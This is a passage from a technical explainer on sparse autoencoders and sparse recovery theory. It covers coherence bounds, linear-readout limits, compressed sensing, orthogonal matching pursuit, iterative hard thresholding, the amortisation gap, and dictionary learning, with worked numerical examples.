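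Coherence is a blunt measure because the single most-overlapping pair of atoms determines it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recommends the Babel function, which is the largest total overlap between any one atom and r others. On language model embeddings, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compared this score for TopK, ReLU and an autoencoder that picks its atoms one at a time. The last learned the dictionary with the most total overlap, but the atoms it used together on an input overlapped less, so the coherence of a whole dictionary is a poor guide to the interference on a given input.

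### One decoder for every support

The Welch bound limits what the coherence theorem can guarantee. Shi and colleagues point out that this limits only one method of proof, and a better linear decoder might still do more. Garg and colleagues settled the question up to logarithmic factors.

For fixed ε, a dimension d of order k² log m is enough for a dictionary and a linear readout to recover all m coefficients to within ε, for every code with at most k nonzero entries between −1 and 1. One construction uses random directions as the dictionary's atoms and reads each feature with its own atom. The total interference is then at most kμ, where μ is the dictionary's coherence, so the error stays within ε if μ is below ε/k. Random directions achieve this once d is of order (log m)/μ².

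As a lower bound, any dictionary with any linear readout needs at least order (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions. The proof uses the matrix whose entry (i, j) is the response of readout i to feature j.

1. The matrix has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. A theorem of Alon shows that a matrix like this must have some sizeable off-diagonal entries if its rank is low.
2. Garg and colleagues apply this to every group of about m/(4k) features. If d is too small, each group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
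3. Pairs this common cannot be spread thinly. By Turán's theorem on graphs, some readout must have at least 2k features that each interfere with it by more than ε/k.
4. At least k of those 2k interfere with the same sign. An input on which exactly these k features are active, all at strength 1, pushes that readout off by more than ε.

The same argument and lower bound apply to a task closer to a sparse autoencoder's, provided k is less than √m. In this task, features are either 0 or 1, and each latent only has to be above its own threshold when its feature is active and at or below it otherwise. This covers ReLU with an offset and JumpReLU, but does not directly cover TopK, whose effective threshold changes with the input.

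Nonlinear decoders that solve for the code for each input can recover every support in a dimension of order k log(m/k), so the k² scaling comes from reading the code with one fixed linear map.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for a particular dictionary, again for features that are 0 or 1 and a separate threshold per latent. When feature i is inactive, its score is highest if the k atoms with the most positive overlaps are active. When it is active, its score is lowest if the k − 1 atoms with the most negative overlaps are active too. A threshold for latent i exists exactly when

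(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, as sizes) < 1.

Some choice of thresholds recovers every support of up to k features if and only if this condition holds for every i. Sorting the rows of a table is enough to check it, whereas the conditions that guarantee recovery by sparse optimisation are hard to verify for a given matrix.

They then worked out the largest such k for two kinds of dictionary. For Gaussian random atoms, it lies between roughly √(d/log m) and √d with 90% probability, up to constant factors. For an equiangular tight frame, a dictionary whose overlaps all have the same size, equal to the Welch bound, it is ⌈1/μ⌉/2, rounded down. This exact result leaves out the special case m = d + 1. The coherence theorem is therefore nearly as good as possible for these dictionaries.

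### A support chosen in advance

An adversary who knows the dictionary can choose active features that all push the same inactive latent upwards. With overlaps of about 1/√d, the contributions of k such features add up to about k/√d, and keeping this below a constant requires d of order k². Real inputs are presumably not chosen this way. If the overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel and their sum is about √(k/d), so d of order k is enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

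Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, makes this precise. Fix a support of k features, and let the coefficients be at most 1 in size. Then draw the atoms independently and uniformly from the unit sphere. The interference on any one latent exceeds ε with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/(2k)). Adding this up over all m latents shows that, without noise, every score is within ε of its coefficient with probability at least 1 − δ if

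d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ).

For fixed ε and δ, this is of order k log m. The result also holds with noise, as long as the noise's standard deviation per dimension is below a constant divided by √(log m).

The two results do not conflict, because they put their quantifiers in a different order:

- Garg and colleagues: there must be one dictionary that works for every support.
- Vompa: for every support, a randomly drawn dictionary works with high probability.

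Vompa's guarantee allows each dictionary to fail on some supports, and different dictionaries may fail on different ones. A stronger guarantee would require a single dictionary to work on every support. We can try to derive it from Vompa's with a union bound over all supports of size k, of which there are at most (em/k)ᵏ. For the total probability of failure to be small, the exponent d/(8k), which comes from setting ε = ½, must exceed k ln(em/k) plus a smaller term. This argument therefore requires d to be of order k² log(m/k), which brings back the factor of k².

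A trained model has one dictionary and many inputs, which matches neither statement exactly. But if the supports are drawn independently of the atoms, averaging over both limits how many dictionaries can fail often. Suppose a random dictionary fails on a random support once in 10,000 times. Then at most one dictionary in 100 can fail on more than one support in 100. This bound depends on the independence assumption, which may not hold in a language model. Training determines the directions of the model's features, and features that often occur together may well end up with related directions.

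Ivanitskiy and colleagues put the randomness in the input instead. They fix the dictionary and let each feature be active independently with probability p, at strength 1. For unit atoms that cover all d dimensions evenly (a tight frame), their theorem guarantees the whole support with probability at least 1 − δ if the expected number of active features, pm, is at most

d · (1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6).

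This allows on the order of d/log m active features, provided μ is well below 1/log m. The thresholds that achieve this are fixed in advance, and each equals one half plus the average interference that the latent receives from the other features.

The distinction is older than sparse autoencoders. *Why Gabor Frames?* (2010) analysed one-step thresholding, which scores every atom once and keeps those above a cut-off. *Two are better than one* (2011) contrasts uniform guarantees, which depend on the most correlated pair of atoms, with results for one-step thresholding that hold for most supports, whatever the values of the nonzero coefficients.

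Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this gap with an equiangular tight frame of 50 atoms in 25 dimensions, where every overlap between two atoms is 1/7 or −1/7. Thresholding can recover every support of up to 3 features in this dictionary, but it fails on at least one support of 4. It still succeeds in their example with 6 active features, where every active feature scores above 6/7 and every inactive feature scores 6/7 or lower.

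### The numbers for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions

The synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has d = 768 and m = 16,384, which are also plausible values for a small language model. We assume that all active coefficients are 1 and that there is no noise.

The Welch bound gives

μ ≥ √(15,616 / (768 × 16,383)) = √0.001241 = 0.0352

and 1/(2 × 0.0352) = 14.2, so the coherence theorem can cover at most 14 active features. Even 14 is out of reach. A real equiangular tight frame with m larger than d + 1 and different from 2d exists only if 1/μ is an odd integer, and here 1/μ is 28.4.

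For random directions, the overlap of two atoms is close to normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√768 = 0.0361. A normal variable is more than 5.78 standard deviations from its mean about once in 134 million draws, and there are 134 million pairs, so the largest overlap should be about 5.78 × 0.0361 = 0.21. Since 1/(2 × 0.21) = 2.4, the theorem covers 2 active features. The typical overlap is almost the same in both cases, 0.036 against 0.035, so the fall from 14 to 2 comes entirely from a few pairs with unusually large overlaps.

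The exact test is slightly less strict for random directions. At k = 3, a typical latent's three largest positive overlaps sum to about 0.41 and its two largest negative ones to about 0.28, for a total of 0.68, well below 1. At k = 4, the total is about 0.94 for a typical latent and probably exceeds 1 for the worst of the 16,384 latents. So the largest k that works for every support is about 3.

For a support chosen in advance, with ε = ½ (so that a threshold of ½ separates the scores) and a 1% failure probability, Vompa's condition becomes 768 ≥ 8k × ln(3,276,800) = 120k, which holds for k up to 6. This figure is proven, but the inequalities behind it are loose. The guarantee of Ivanitskiy and colleagues is even looser at this size. With the same failure probability, it requires a coherence below 0.05 to allow any active features, while random directions have a coherence of 0.21.

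A sharper estimate uses the distribution of the scores, which *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly for Gaussian random atoms and equal coefficients. Given the length of x, the inactive scores are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖x‖/√d. The active scores have nearly the same spread around a mean of ‖x‖²/k. Since ‖x‖² is close to k, the active mean is about 1 and, for d = 768, the standard deviation is about √(k/768).

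Whether one pass of top-k finds the right features depends on the extremes. The largest of about 16,000 normal variables lies roughly 3.84 standard deviations above the mean. The smallest of 8 lies about 1.15 below it, and the smallest of 32 about 1.86 below.

For k = 8, the standard deviation is √(8/768) = 0.102. The largest inactive score is about 3.84 × 0.102 = 0.39, and the smallest active score is about 1 − 1.15 × 0.102 = 0.88. A threshold of 0.6 should give an error on fewer than one input in 5,000.

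For k = 32, the standard deviation is √(32/768) = 0.204. The largest inactive score is about 0.78 and the smallest active score about 0.62, so no threshold separates the two groups.

The largest inactive score and the smallest active score cross at about k = 24, where both are near 0.7. A threshold of ½ would fail much earlier, near k = 13, because the thousands of inactive features produce more extreme scores than the few active ones.

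| Guarantee or estimate | Dictionary | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence theorem, every support | At the Welch bound (no such dictionary exists at this size) | 14 |
| Coherence theorem, every support | Random directions | 2 |
| Exact test of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, every support (estimate) | Random directions | about 3 |
| Bound of Vompa, support chosen in advance, 99% | Random directions | 6 |
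| Normal estimate, typical support | Random directions | about 24 |

The gap between the last two kinds of row is real for TopK. At k = 10, it easily recovers a typical support, but it fails when the ten active features are the ones whose atoms overlap most with the atom of some inactive feature. The inactive feature then scores about 1.26, while the active ones average about 1.14 because they also reinforce one another. Such supports are a tiny fraction of the total, and whether they occur on a model's inputs depends on which features the model tends to activate together.

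Exact recovery fails if TopK picks even one wrong feature, but beyond k = 24 the errors increase gradually. By the normal estimate, TopK picks about 29 of the 32 active features and 3 wrong ones at k = 32, and only about half of the active features at k = 100.

Unequal coefficients do much more damage, because the spread of the interference depends on the sum of the squared coefficients, and one strong feature can dominate that sum. At k = 8, equal coefficients left a wide gap. If one of the eight features instead has strength 10, the squares add up to 107, and the standard deviation rises from 0.102 to √(107/768) = 0.37. The largest inactive score is then about 1.43, and roughly 60 inactive features score above 1, the typical score of the seven weak features. TopK selects the strong feature but misses most of the others. This may be the more realistic case for language models, since Vompa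 found that the coefficients of autoencoders trained on Qwen3-4B fall off steeply from a few very large values.

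## What iterative decoders recover that one pass misses

When one active feature has strength 10 and seven have strength 1, one pass of top-k in 768 dimensions misses most of the weak ones, although the activation still contains them. If we subtract the strong feature and score the remainder again, the largest score among inactive features falls from about 1.43 to about 0.37, well below the scores of the seven weak features.

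Iterative decoders solve a new problem for each input, which is called per-sample inference. A sparse autoencoder instead uses an amortised encoder, a fixed map learned once and applied to every input. If the dictionary D is still known, the accuracy lost by using the fixed map depends on how much an activation determines about its true features in principle, and on how much of that a computationally practical algorithm can recover.

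### Activations with only one sparse explanation

With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes satisfy x = Dz, even without noise. In *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, Donoho and Elad (2003) proved that a code for x is the unique sparsest one if it has fewer than spark/2 nonzero entries. The spark, a term they introduced, is the smallest number of atoms in D that are linearly dependent.

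To prove this, suppose two different codes z and z′ both produce x. Then D(z − z′) = 0, so the atoms at the nonzero entries of z − z′ are linearly dependent, and there must be at least spark of them. The number of nonzero entries in z − z′ is at most the number in z plus the number in z′, so if z has fewer than spark/2, z′ must have more than spark/2.

Any two atoms of the pentagon are independent and any three are dependent, so its spark is 3 and the theorem covers only one active feature. This agrees with the earlier example, where features 1 and 3 together gave the same vector as feature 2 alone. The triangle of red, green and blue also has a spark of 3, but two active colours caused no ambiguity there because amounts of light cannot be negative. Under the theorem, which allows negative coefficients, red plus green and minus blue are two descriptions of the same vector.

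For signed codes the condition is also necessary. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) states that every combination of k atoms has a unique k-term code if and only if k is less than half the dictionary's spark.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, point out that a dictionary of random Gaussian atoms has a spark of d + 1 with probability 1. In 768 dimensions, a noiseless activation therefore determines its code whenever at most 384 features are active, whereas one pass of top-k recovers a typical support with equal strengths only up to about 24 active features.

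The direct way to find that code is to try every support, but 16,384 features have roughly 10⁹⁹ supports of size 32. The general problem is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm is likely to solve it for every dictionary. The theorem also does not guarantee recovery from noisy activations, because two very different sparse codes may produce distinct but almost equal activations.

### Recovery from about k log(m/k) dimensions

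Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to reconstruct a long sparse list of numbers from a short list of linear measurements. The activation x plays the part of the d measurements, and the code z is the list of m numbers to reconstruct. The field's main device is to replace the count of nonzero entries with the sum of their sizes:

minimise |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ| subject to Dz = x.

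This problem, known as basis pursuit or L1 minimisation, is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. A small example shows why it favours sparse codes. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), every code for the vector x = (1, 1) has the form (1 − t, 1 − t, 1.41t). The sum of the absolute values is 2 − 0.59t for t between 0 and 1, and outside that range it is larger than at the nearer endpoint. The minimum is therefore at t = 1, where only the third atom is active. Minimising the sum of squares would instead give t = ½, with all three atoms active.

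A ReLU autoencoder also has an L1 term, but training uses it only to shape the encoder's weights, and the encoder doesn't solve the minimisation for each new activation. Basis pursuit also avoids shrinking the coefficients when it finds the right support, because it requires exact reconstruction.

The condition that makes this work for every sparse code is the restricted isometry property. For a given sparsity s, let δₛ be the smallest number such that

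(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s nonzero entries. A small δₛ means that the dictionary nearly preserves the length of all such codes. For s = 2 and atoms of length 1, δ₂ is exactly the mutual coherence, so the property extends coherence from pairs of atoms to larger groups.

If δ₂ₖ is below 1, two distinct k-sparse codes always give different activations, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and so cannot map to zero. Under a stricter condition, L1 minimisation can recover the code efficiently. Vompa cites a 2008 theorem of Candès by which δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.41, guarantees this recovery, with an error proportional to any noise.

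Random dictionaries have the restricted isometry property, with high probability, once d exceeds a constant times s log(m/s). Bounding δₛ by adding up overlaps gives only δₛ ≤ (s − 1)μ, which requires d of order s². The extra factor of s comes from the bound, not from any real loss of length. In the worst case for one pass, k features of strength 1 together raise an inactive latent's score to 1, the same as an active latent's. But the activation has length about √k, so an unwanted component of size 1 barely changes its length.

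Garg and colleagues compare L1 minimisation with a linear readout that must work on every support. For a model with a million features and 100 active at once, with natural logarithms and unknown constants set to one, the growth rates give the following dimensions.

| Decoder | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, random atoms, no noise | 2k | 200 |
| L1 minimisation, every support | k ln(m/k) | about 920 |
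| One linear pass, support chosen in advance | k ln m | about 1,380 |
| One linear pass, every support | (k²/ln k) · ln(m/k) | about 20,000 |

The largest activations that the Qwen-Scope autoencoders cover have 5,120 dimensions, between 920 and 20,000. If the formulas were accurate, a model with activations of this size could hold codes that L1 minimisation can read but no fixed linear readout can read on every input.

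These numbers only compare growth rates. Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound for errors above k^1.5 · √5/√m, which here is 2.2. That is larger than any coefficient in their setting, so the theorem does not formally cover these numbers. The constants also matter. With its actual constants, an error of ½ and a 1% failure rate, Vompa's bound for one pass on a support chosen in advance gives about 15,300 dimensions rather than 1,380.

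On typical supports, one pass and L1 minimisation have almost the same growth rates. The factor of 20 in the table comes from supports that are rare under random activity. For typical inputs, the main reasons to use an iterative decoder are its better constant factors and its better recovery when coefficients are unequal.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Linear programs are slow to solve for millions of activations. Two simpler algorithms have nearly the same guarantees and work by using the residual, the part of x that the current code does not reconstruct.

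Orthogonal matching pursuit finds one atom at a time. It starts with an empty set S and the residual r = x, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the score dᵢ · r of every atom against the residual, and add the atom with the largest absolute score to S.
2. Find the coefficients on S that minimise the squared distance from x.
3. Set r to x minus this new reconstruction.

Orthogonal matching pursuit stops after k rounds or when the residual is small enough, and the residual rule doesn't require knowing k. Plain matching pursuit doesn't refit the coefficients of all the chosen atoms after each selection. It only subtracts the chosen atom times its score from the residual, so it may choose the same atom again later.

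Tropp proved that both orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimisation recover every code with

k < ½(1/μ + 1)

active features, whatever their strengths. At a coherence of 0.05 this allows 10 features. The coherence theorem for one pass also allows 10, but only if all of them are equally strong.

Recovery doesn't depend on feature strength because each round needs only one correct pick. Suppose the residual is a combination of the k active atoms, and let c be its largest coefficient in absolute value. The atom with that coefficient scores at least c(1 − (k − 1)μ), and an inactive atom scores at most ckμ. Tropp's condition makes the first bound larger, so the highest-scoring atom is active. It hasn't been chosen before, because the least-squares step leaves the residual perpendicular to every chosen atom. The next residual is again a combination of active atoms, so the argument repeats until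 all k are found. One pass of top-k works only if the weakest active feature outscores every inactive one while the strong features are still present, whereas the pursuit can pick the weak features after removing the strong ones.

Tropp also gives a sharper test for a particular support. Each inactive atom has a best approximation by the active atoms. If the absolute coefficients in that approximation sum to less than 1 for every inactive atom, both algorithms succeed whatever the strengths of the active atoms. For orthogonal matching pursuit, the test is essentially the best possible.

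Orthogonal matching pursuit can fail when the coefficients that best approximate an inactive atom from the active ones have absolute values summing to more than 1. Suppose the active atoms are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both at strength 1, so the input x is (1, 1, 0), and the inactive atom is (0.65, 0.65, 0.394). The best approximation of the inactive atom has coefficients 0.65 and 0.65, which sum to 1.3. The three atoms' scores against x are 1, 1 and 1.3, so the pursuit picks the inactive atom first and cannot have the right pair after two rounds. A third round would correct the code, because the refit would then give the inactive atom a coefficient of zero. L1 minimisation succeeds on this example because only one code reproduces x.

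### Iterative hard thresholding

The second algorithm keeps k atoms throughout and revises all of them together. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*, define it by starting from z⁰ = 0 and repeating

zⁿ⁺¹ = Topₖ( zⁿ + Dᵀ(x − Dzⁿ) ),

where Topₖ keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Since z⁰ is zero, the first step is z¹ = Topₖ(Dᵀx). This is a sparse autoencoder's encoder with tied weights, W = Dᵀ, and no offsets. Strictly it is the AbsTopK rule, which coincides with TopK when the k largest scores in absolute value are positive. A TopK encoder with tied weights therefore runs iterative hard thresholding and stops after one step.

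What the later steps add is visible in the scores. As before, let H be the matrix of overlaps between different atoms, so that the scores on the first pass are z + Hz, coefficient plus interference. Without noise, substituting x = Dz into the update gives

zⁿ + Dᵀ(x − Dzⁿ) = z + H(z − zⁿ).

The interference now comes only from the error in the current code. As the error shrinks, the interference shrinks with it.

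Blumensath and Davies proved how fast this happens. Rescale the dictionary so that no code with up to 3k nonzero entries gets longer, and suppose that none loses as much as an eighth of its squared length. Then, for a k-sparse code z,

‖z − zⁿ‖ ≤ 2⁻ⁿ‖z‖ + 4‖ε‖.

Each step halves the bound on the error until only the noise term is left. Without noise, the support must be correct once the error is smaller than the weakest active coefficient, because omitting any active feature would make the error at least as large as that feature's coefficient.

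If one feature has strength 10 and seven have strength 1, ‖z‖ is 10.3. The bound is 5.2 after one step, so for a single pass the theorem guarantees nothing about the weak features. After four steps the bound is 0.65, which is small enough to determine the support.

The assumption is very restrictive at realistic sizes. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.21. Two atoms with that overlap can stretch one code to 1.21 times its squared length and shrink another to 0.79 times, a relative loss of 35%. The theorem allows only 12.5%, so it does not cover even one active feature in this dictionary. Researchers also can't simply check whether a given dictionary has the property, because in general no practical way to compute δₛ is known. The guarantee describes how the algorithm scales, and how well it works at a particular size has to be tested empirically.

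### One residual update, worked through

Let the three atoms be

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0.4, 0, 0.917),

and let x = 3d₁ + d₂ = (3, 1, 0). The only overlap is 0.4, between d₁ and d₃. The scores are 3, 1 and 1.2, so top-2 picks features 1 and 3. Feature 3 is inactive, and its whole score is interference, 3 × 0.4.

Orthogonal matching pursuit picks feature 1 first and fits a coefficient of 3. This leaves a residual of (0, 1, 0), which gives features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0, 1 and 0. Subtracting feature 1 has removed its interference with feature 3's score, so the second round picks feature 2. The refit then gives the exact coefficients, 3 and 1.

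Iterative hard thresholding starts from the first pass's wrong answer, z¹ = (3, 0, 1.2). The residual is x − 3d₁ − 1.2d₃ = (−0.48, 1, −1.1), and its scores are −0.48, 1 and −1.2. Adding them to z¹ gives (2.52, 1, 0), so top-2 now picks features 1 and 2, the correct support. The first coefficient is still 0.48 too low because the update was computed with d₃ still in the code. Another update gives (3, 1, 0.19), and dropping the smallest entry leaves the exact code.

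A sparse autoencoder could also get this example right in one pass if its encoder rows differed from its atoms. The rows (1, 0, −0.436), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.09) give scores of exactly 3, 1 and 0. These are the rows of D's inverse, which exists because there are only three atoms in three dimensions. Under superposition, D has no inverse, and training the encoder separately cannot remove all the interference.

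### The amortisation gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved a formal version of this observation in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. If m is greater than d and at least two features can be active at once, no encoder made of a linear map followed by ReLU returns the exact coefficients of every sparse code. Compressed sensing does recover them when the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property, so the loss, called the amortisation gap, comes from the encoder, not from missing information.

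Let R = WD be the m × m matrix whose entry Rᵢⱼ is the response of latent i to feature j at strength 1.

1. W and D pass through d dimensions, so R has rank at most d.
2. When feature i is active alone, latent i must output its coefficient, so Rᵢᵢ = 1.
3. When features i and j are both active at strength 1, latent i must still output 1. Its score is Rᵢᵢ + Rᵢⱼ, so Rᵢⱼ = 0.
4. This holds for every pair, so R is the identity matrix, which has rank m. That contradicts step 1.

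An offset does not help, because the output must be correct at more than one strength. The argument assumes only that an active latent passes its score on unchanged, so it covers both TopK and JumpReLU.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of the coefficients for every sparse code. Recovering the exact support is easier. When few features are active, separate thresholds can find every support in a suitable dictionary, and a least-squares fit on that support then gives the coefficients. Earlier positive results for autoencoders assume that codes come from a random distribution and accept a small failure rate. O'Neill and colleagues see no conflict between those results and the theorem. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the gap, which can be small when few features are active, since order k² log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout to come within ε of every coefficient.

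*The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that a better selection rule could close the gap between one-pass and iterative decoders. It analyses the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, in which one linear layer compresses a sparse vector and another, followed by ReLU, rebuilds it. The features are independent and equally common, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. In large trained networks of this kind, the interference on each output behaves like normally distributed noise. The input fully determines this interference, but each output has only its own score to work with and can't separate its feature's strength from the interference. The paper shows that at high sparsity, replacing ReLU with any other rule that acts on single scores or selects among them reduces the loss by at most a constant factor. A residual update gets around this limit by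 using the other latents' estimates to work out the interference and subtract it.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active per input. Sixteen generic atoms in 8 dimensions have a spark of 9, so a code with 3 active features is always the unique sparsest one for its input. The study fixed the decoder at the true dictionary and compared three ways of producing the code. The first was the usual linear encoder followed by a nonlinearity. The second was a multilayer perceptron with a hidden layer of width 32 or 256. The third started from the autoencoder's code and improved it for each input by gradient steps on the squared error plus an L1 penalty.

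The MCC here is the correlation across inputs between a latent's coefficient and that of its matched feature, averaged over features, so it compares coefficients instead of directions. The perceptrons scored nearly 10% higher than the linear encoder, with little difference between widths. Per-sample optimisation scored highest, at around 0.75. When some features were much more common and stronger than others, following a Zipf distribution, the top scores rose to around 0.85 and the order of the methods stayed broadly the same.

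The coefficients came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative, and a ReLU latent cannot output negative values. This may partly explain why the score was not perfect. The problem also has unusually few dimensions for each active feature, fewer than 3. The synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has about 23, which makes it much easier for a one-pass encoder.

In a larger experiment, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active, O'Neill and colleagues trained the encoders directly on the true codes, which interpretability researchers never have. The linear encoder still did worse than the perceptrons, by a slightly larger margin than in the same test at the smaller size. This is better evidence of a limit in the encoder itself, because errors in the dictionary or the reconstruction loss cannot explain the gap. O'Neill and colleagues left tests of TopK and JumpReLU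 to future work.

### Refinement inside an autoencoder

Vompa built the iteration into a sparse autoencoder, called IHT-SAE. An ordinary TopK encoder with its own weights produces a first code h. The network then repeats the update

h ← TopK( h + ηₙ Dᵀ(x − b − Dh) )

with a ReLU after each selection. The step sizes ηₙ are learned, and D is the decoder's own dictionary. Zero updates give a plain TopK autoencoder. Each update costs roughly as much as one pass through a TopK autoencoder.

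The synthetic test used 1,024 random feature directions in 128 dimensions, with up to 49 active at once. By the normal estimate used earlier, one pass can exactly recover at most about 6 active features of equal strength, so most of the tested range is beyond that limit. Strengths were random, with a minimum of 0.1 so that no active feature was too faint to detect. The test was run both without noise and with noise at a tenth of the signal's power.

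Vompa trained autoencoders with 0 to 32 updates, along with a matching pursuit autoencoder, the design from *From Flat to Hierarchical* that picks atoms one at a time. Refinement recovered features that the single pass missed, as measured by F1 score on the support. Each autoencoder learned its own dictionary, however, so the gain reflects both better inference and any effect it had on the dictionary. IHT-SAE also has the practical advantage that its number of updates doesn't depend on k. A matching pursuit autoencoder ideally runs one round per active feature, so the researcher has to know how many features are active.

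On real models, the two designs performed differently. Vompa trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, using short children's stories, and on a layer of CLIP, a vision model, using photographs of pets. The autoencoders had k = 32 and four latents per activation dimension. The table gives the explained variance and the increase in the model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations, both averaged over three training runs.

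| Encoder | CLIP, explained variance | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, explained variance | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 updates | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 updates | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 updates | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 rounds | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

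On CLIP, four updates halved the added loss, and matching pursuit did only a little better. On Qwen3-4B, four updates made no clear difference and more updates made things worse, while matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half. Explained variance is uninformative on Qwen3-4B because a few very large coefficients carry nearly all the variance, so every method scores about 0.999.

### Why steep decay favours matching pursuit

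Vompa's explanation is the shape of the coefficients, which fall off steeply in Qwen3-4B and are flatter in CLIP. Suppose each active feature is at most α times as strong as the one before it. At the first round of matching pursuit, the coefficients add up to at most z₁/(1 − α), however many features are active. The strongest feature therefore beats every inactive one if

μ(1 + α)/(1 − α) < 1.

One pass has to rank the weakest active feature correctly despite interference from the strongest. With eight features that halve in strength each time, the sum-based version of the coherence theorem requires a coherence below about 1/500. An iterative decoder's first round only needs the strongest feature to outscore the inactive ones. For the same halving strengths (α = ½), this requires a coherence below ⅓ for any k. Later rounds repeat the comparison for the next strongest feature, with small corrections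 for imperfect subtraction.

If the strongest of those eight features has strength 1, the largest score among inactive features would be about 0.16 with 16,384 random atoms in 768 dimensions. Top-8 would find the three features with strengths 1, ½ and ¼, but most of its other five picks would be inactive features.

Iterative hard thresholding also removes interference, but it has to estimate the strong coefficient while weaker atoms, some of them wrong, are still in the code. The three-atom example shows the effect if the strong feature has strength 300 instead of 3. The codes are then:

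| Step | Code | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (300, 0, 120) | wrong |
| 2 | (252, 1, 0) | right |
| 3 | (300, 0, 19.2) | wrong |
| 4 | (292.3, 1, 0) | right |
| 5 | (300, 0, 3.1) | wrong |
| 6 | (298.8, 1, 0) | right |
| 7 | (300, 1, 0) | right and exact |

At step 2 the strong coefficient is 48 too low. This error causes interference of 0.4 × 48 = 19.2 on feature 3, which again displaces the weak feature from the support. The support stops changing only when the error in the strong coefficient times the overlap is less than 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit finishes in two rounds at any strength, because its first round removes the strong feature completely.

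This fits the results on Qwen3-4B but does not fully explain them. IHT-SAE's learned step sizes could damp such swings. The example improves with enough steps, whereas the added loss rose between 4 and 16 updates. Each encoder was also trained with its own dictionary, so the atoms may account for some of the difference. A lower loss on Qwen3-4B cannot show that matching pursuit found the true features, since good reconstruction is possible without them.

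## Learning the dictionary from data

The guarantees for top-k and for iterative decoders assume that the true dictionary is known, but someone training a sparse autoencoder has only activations and must learn both the dictionary and the codes from them.

### Two unknowns at once

If the activations are the columns of a matrix X and their codes are the columns of Z, the model is X = DZ plus noise. Learning the dictionary means factoring X into D and a sparse Z. L1 minimisation can often find each column of Z separately when D is known, but when D is also unknown, the codes and atoms depend on each other. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions has 12.6 million entries to find.

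The joint problem of learning the dictionary D and the codes isn't convex. If the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a dictionary that lists them in the opposite order fits the data equally well. In a convex problem, the average of two best solutions would also be a best solution, but here the average has the atom (0.5, 0.5) twice and can only reconstruct points on one line. A dictionary with m atoms has m! equally good orderings with worse dictionaries in between, so a method that improves D step by step can get stuck.

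Errors in D also cause errors in the codes. If a learned atom differs from its true feature by a vector of length δ, its overlap with another feature can be as large as μ + δ instead of μ. The extra interference can make the selection step pick the wrong features, and the atoms are then fitted to the wrong data.

### Alternating between codes and atoms

Classical dictionary learning handles the two unknowns in turn. It starts from some dictionary and repeats two steps:

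1. Coding: hold D fixed and find a sparse code for each activation, for example with orthogonal matching pursuit or an L1 penalty.
2. Dictionary update: hold the codes, or only their supports, fixed and change the atoms to reduce the error.

The method of optimal directions does the second step by keeping Z fixed and solving for the whole of D at once, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. K-SVD updates one atom at a time. For atom j, it takes only the activations that use j and subtracts the contributions of all their other atoms. If the other atoms are right, the remainders are all multiples of one direction. K-SVD uses a singular value decomposition to find the single direction that fits them best, then replaces both the atom and its coefficients. Makhzani and Frey point out that both methods need a lot of computation, because the method of optimal directions inverts a large matrix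 at every step and K-SVD needs a decomposition for every atom.

When the supports are right, one K-SVD update can correct a large error in an atom. Suppose each input has one active feature, and one feature's atom is 30 degrees off. The inputs that use this atom all lie on the feature's true line, so the update puts the atom exactly on that line.

Alternation can also stop at a wrong dictionary. Suppose again that one feature is active per input, at strength 1, and that three features are equally common. Feature 1 is perpendicular to features 2 and 3, which are 60 degrees apart. Two atoms start close to feature 1, and a third starts halfway between features 2 and 3. The coding step assigns inputs with feature 1 to the closer of the first two atoms and all other inputs to the third. The update moves the closer atom onto feature 1 but leaves the third where it is, because the halfway direction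 is the best single direction for features 2 and 3 together. After that, the dictionary stops changing. It explains 83% of the squared length of the data, but features 2 and 3 share an atom and one atom is unused.

Practical versions of K-SVD replace an idle atom with a badly reconstructed input, which would fix this case. The auxiliary loss for dead latents serves a similar purpose in sparse autoencoders.

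### When the data determine the dictionary

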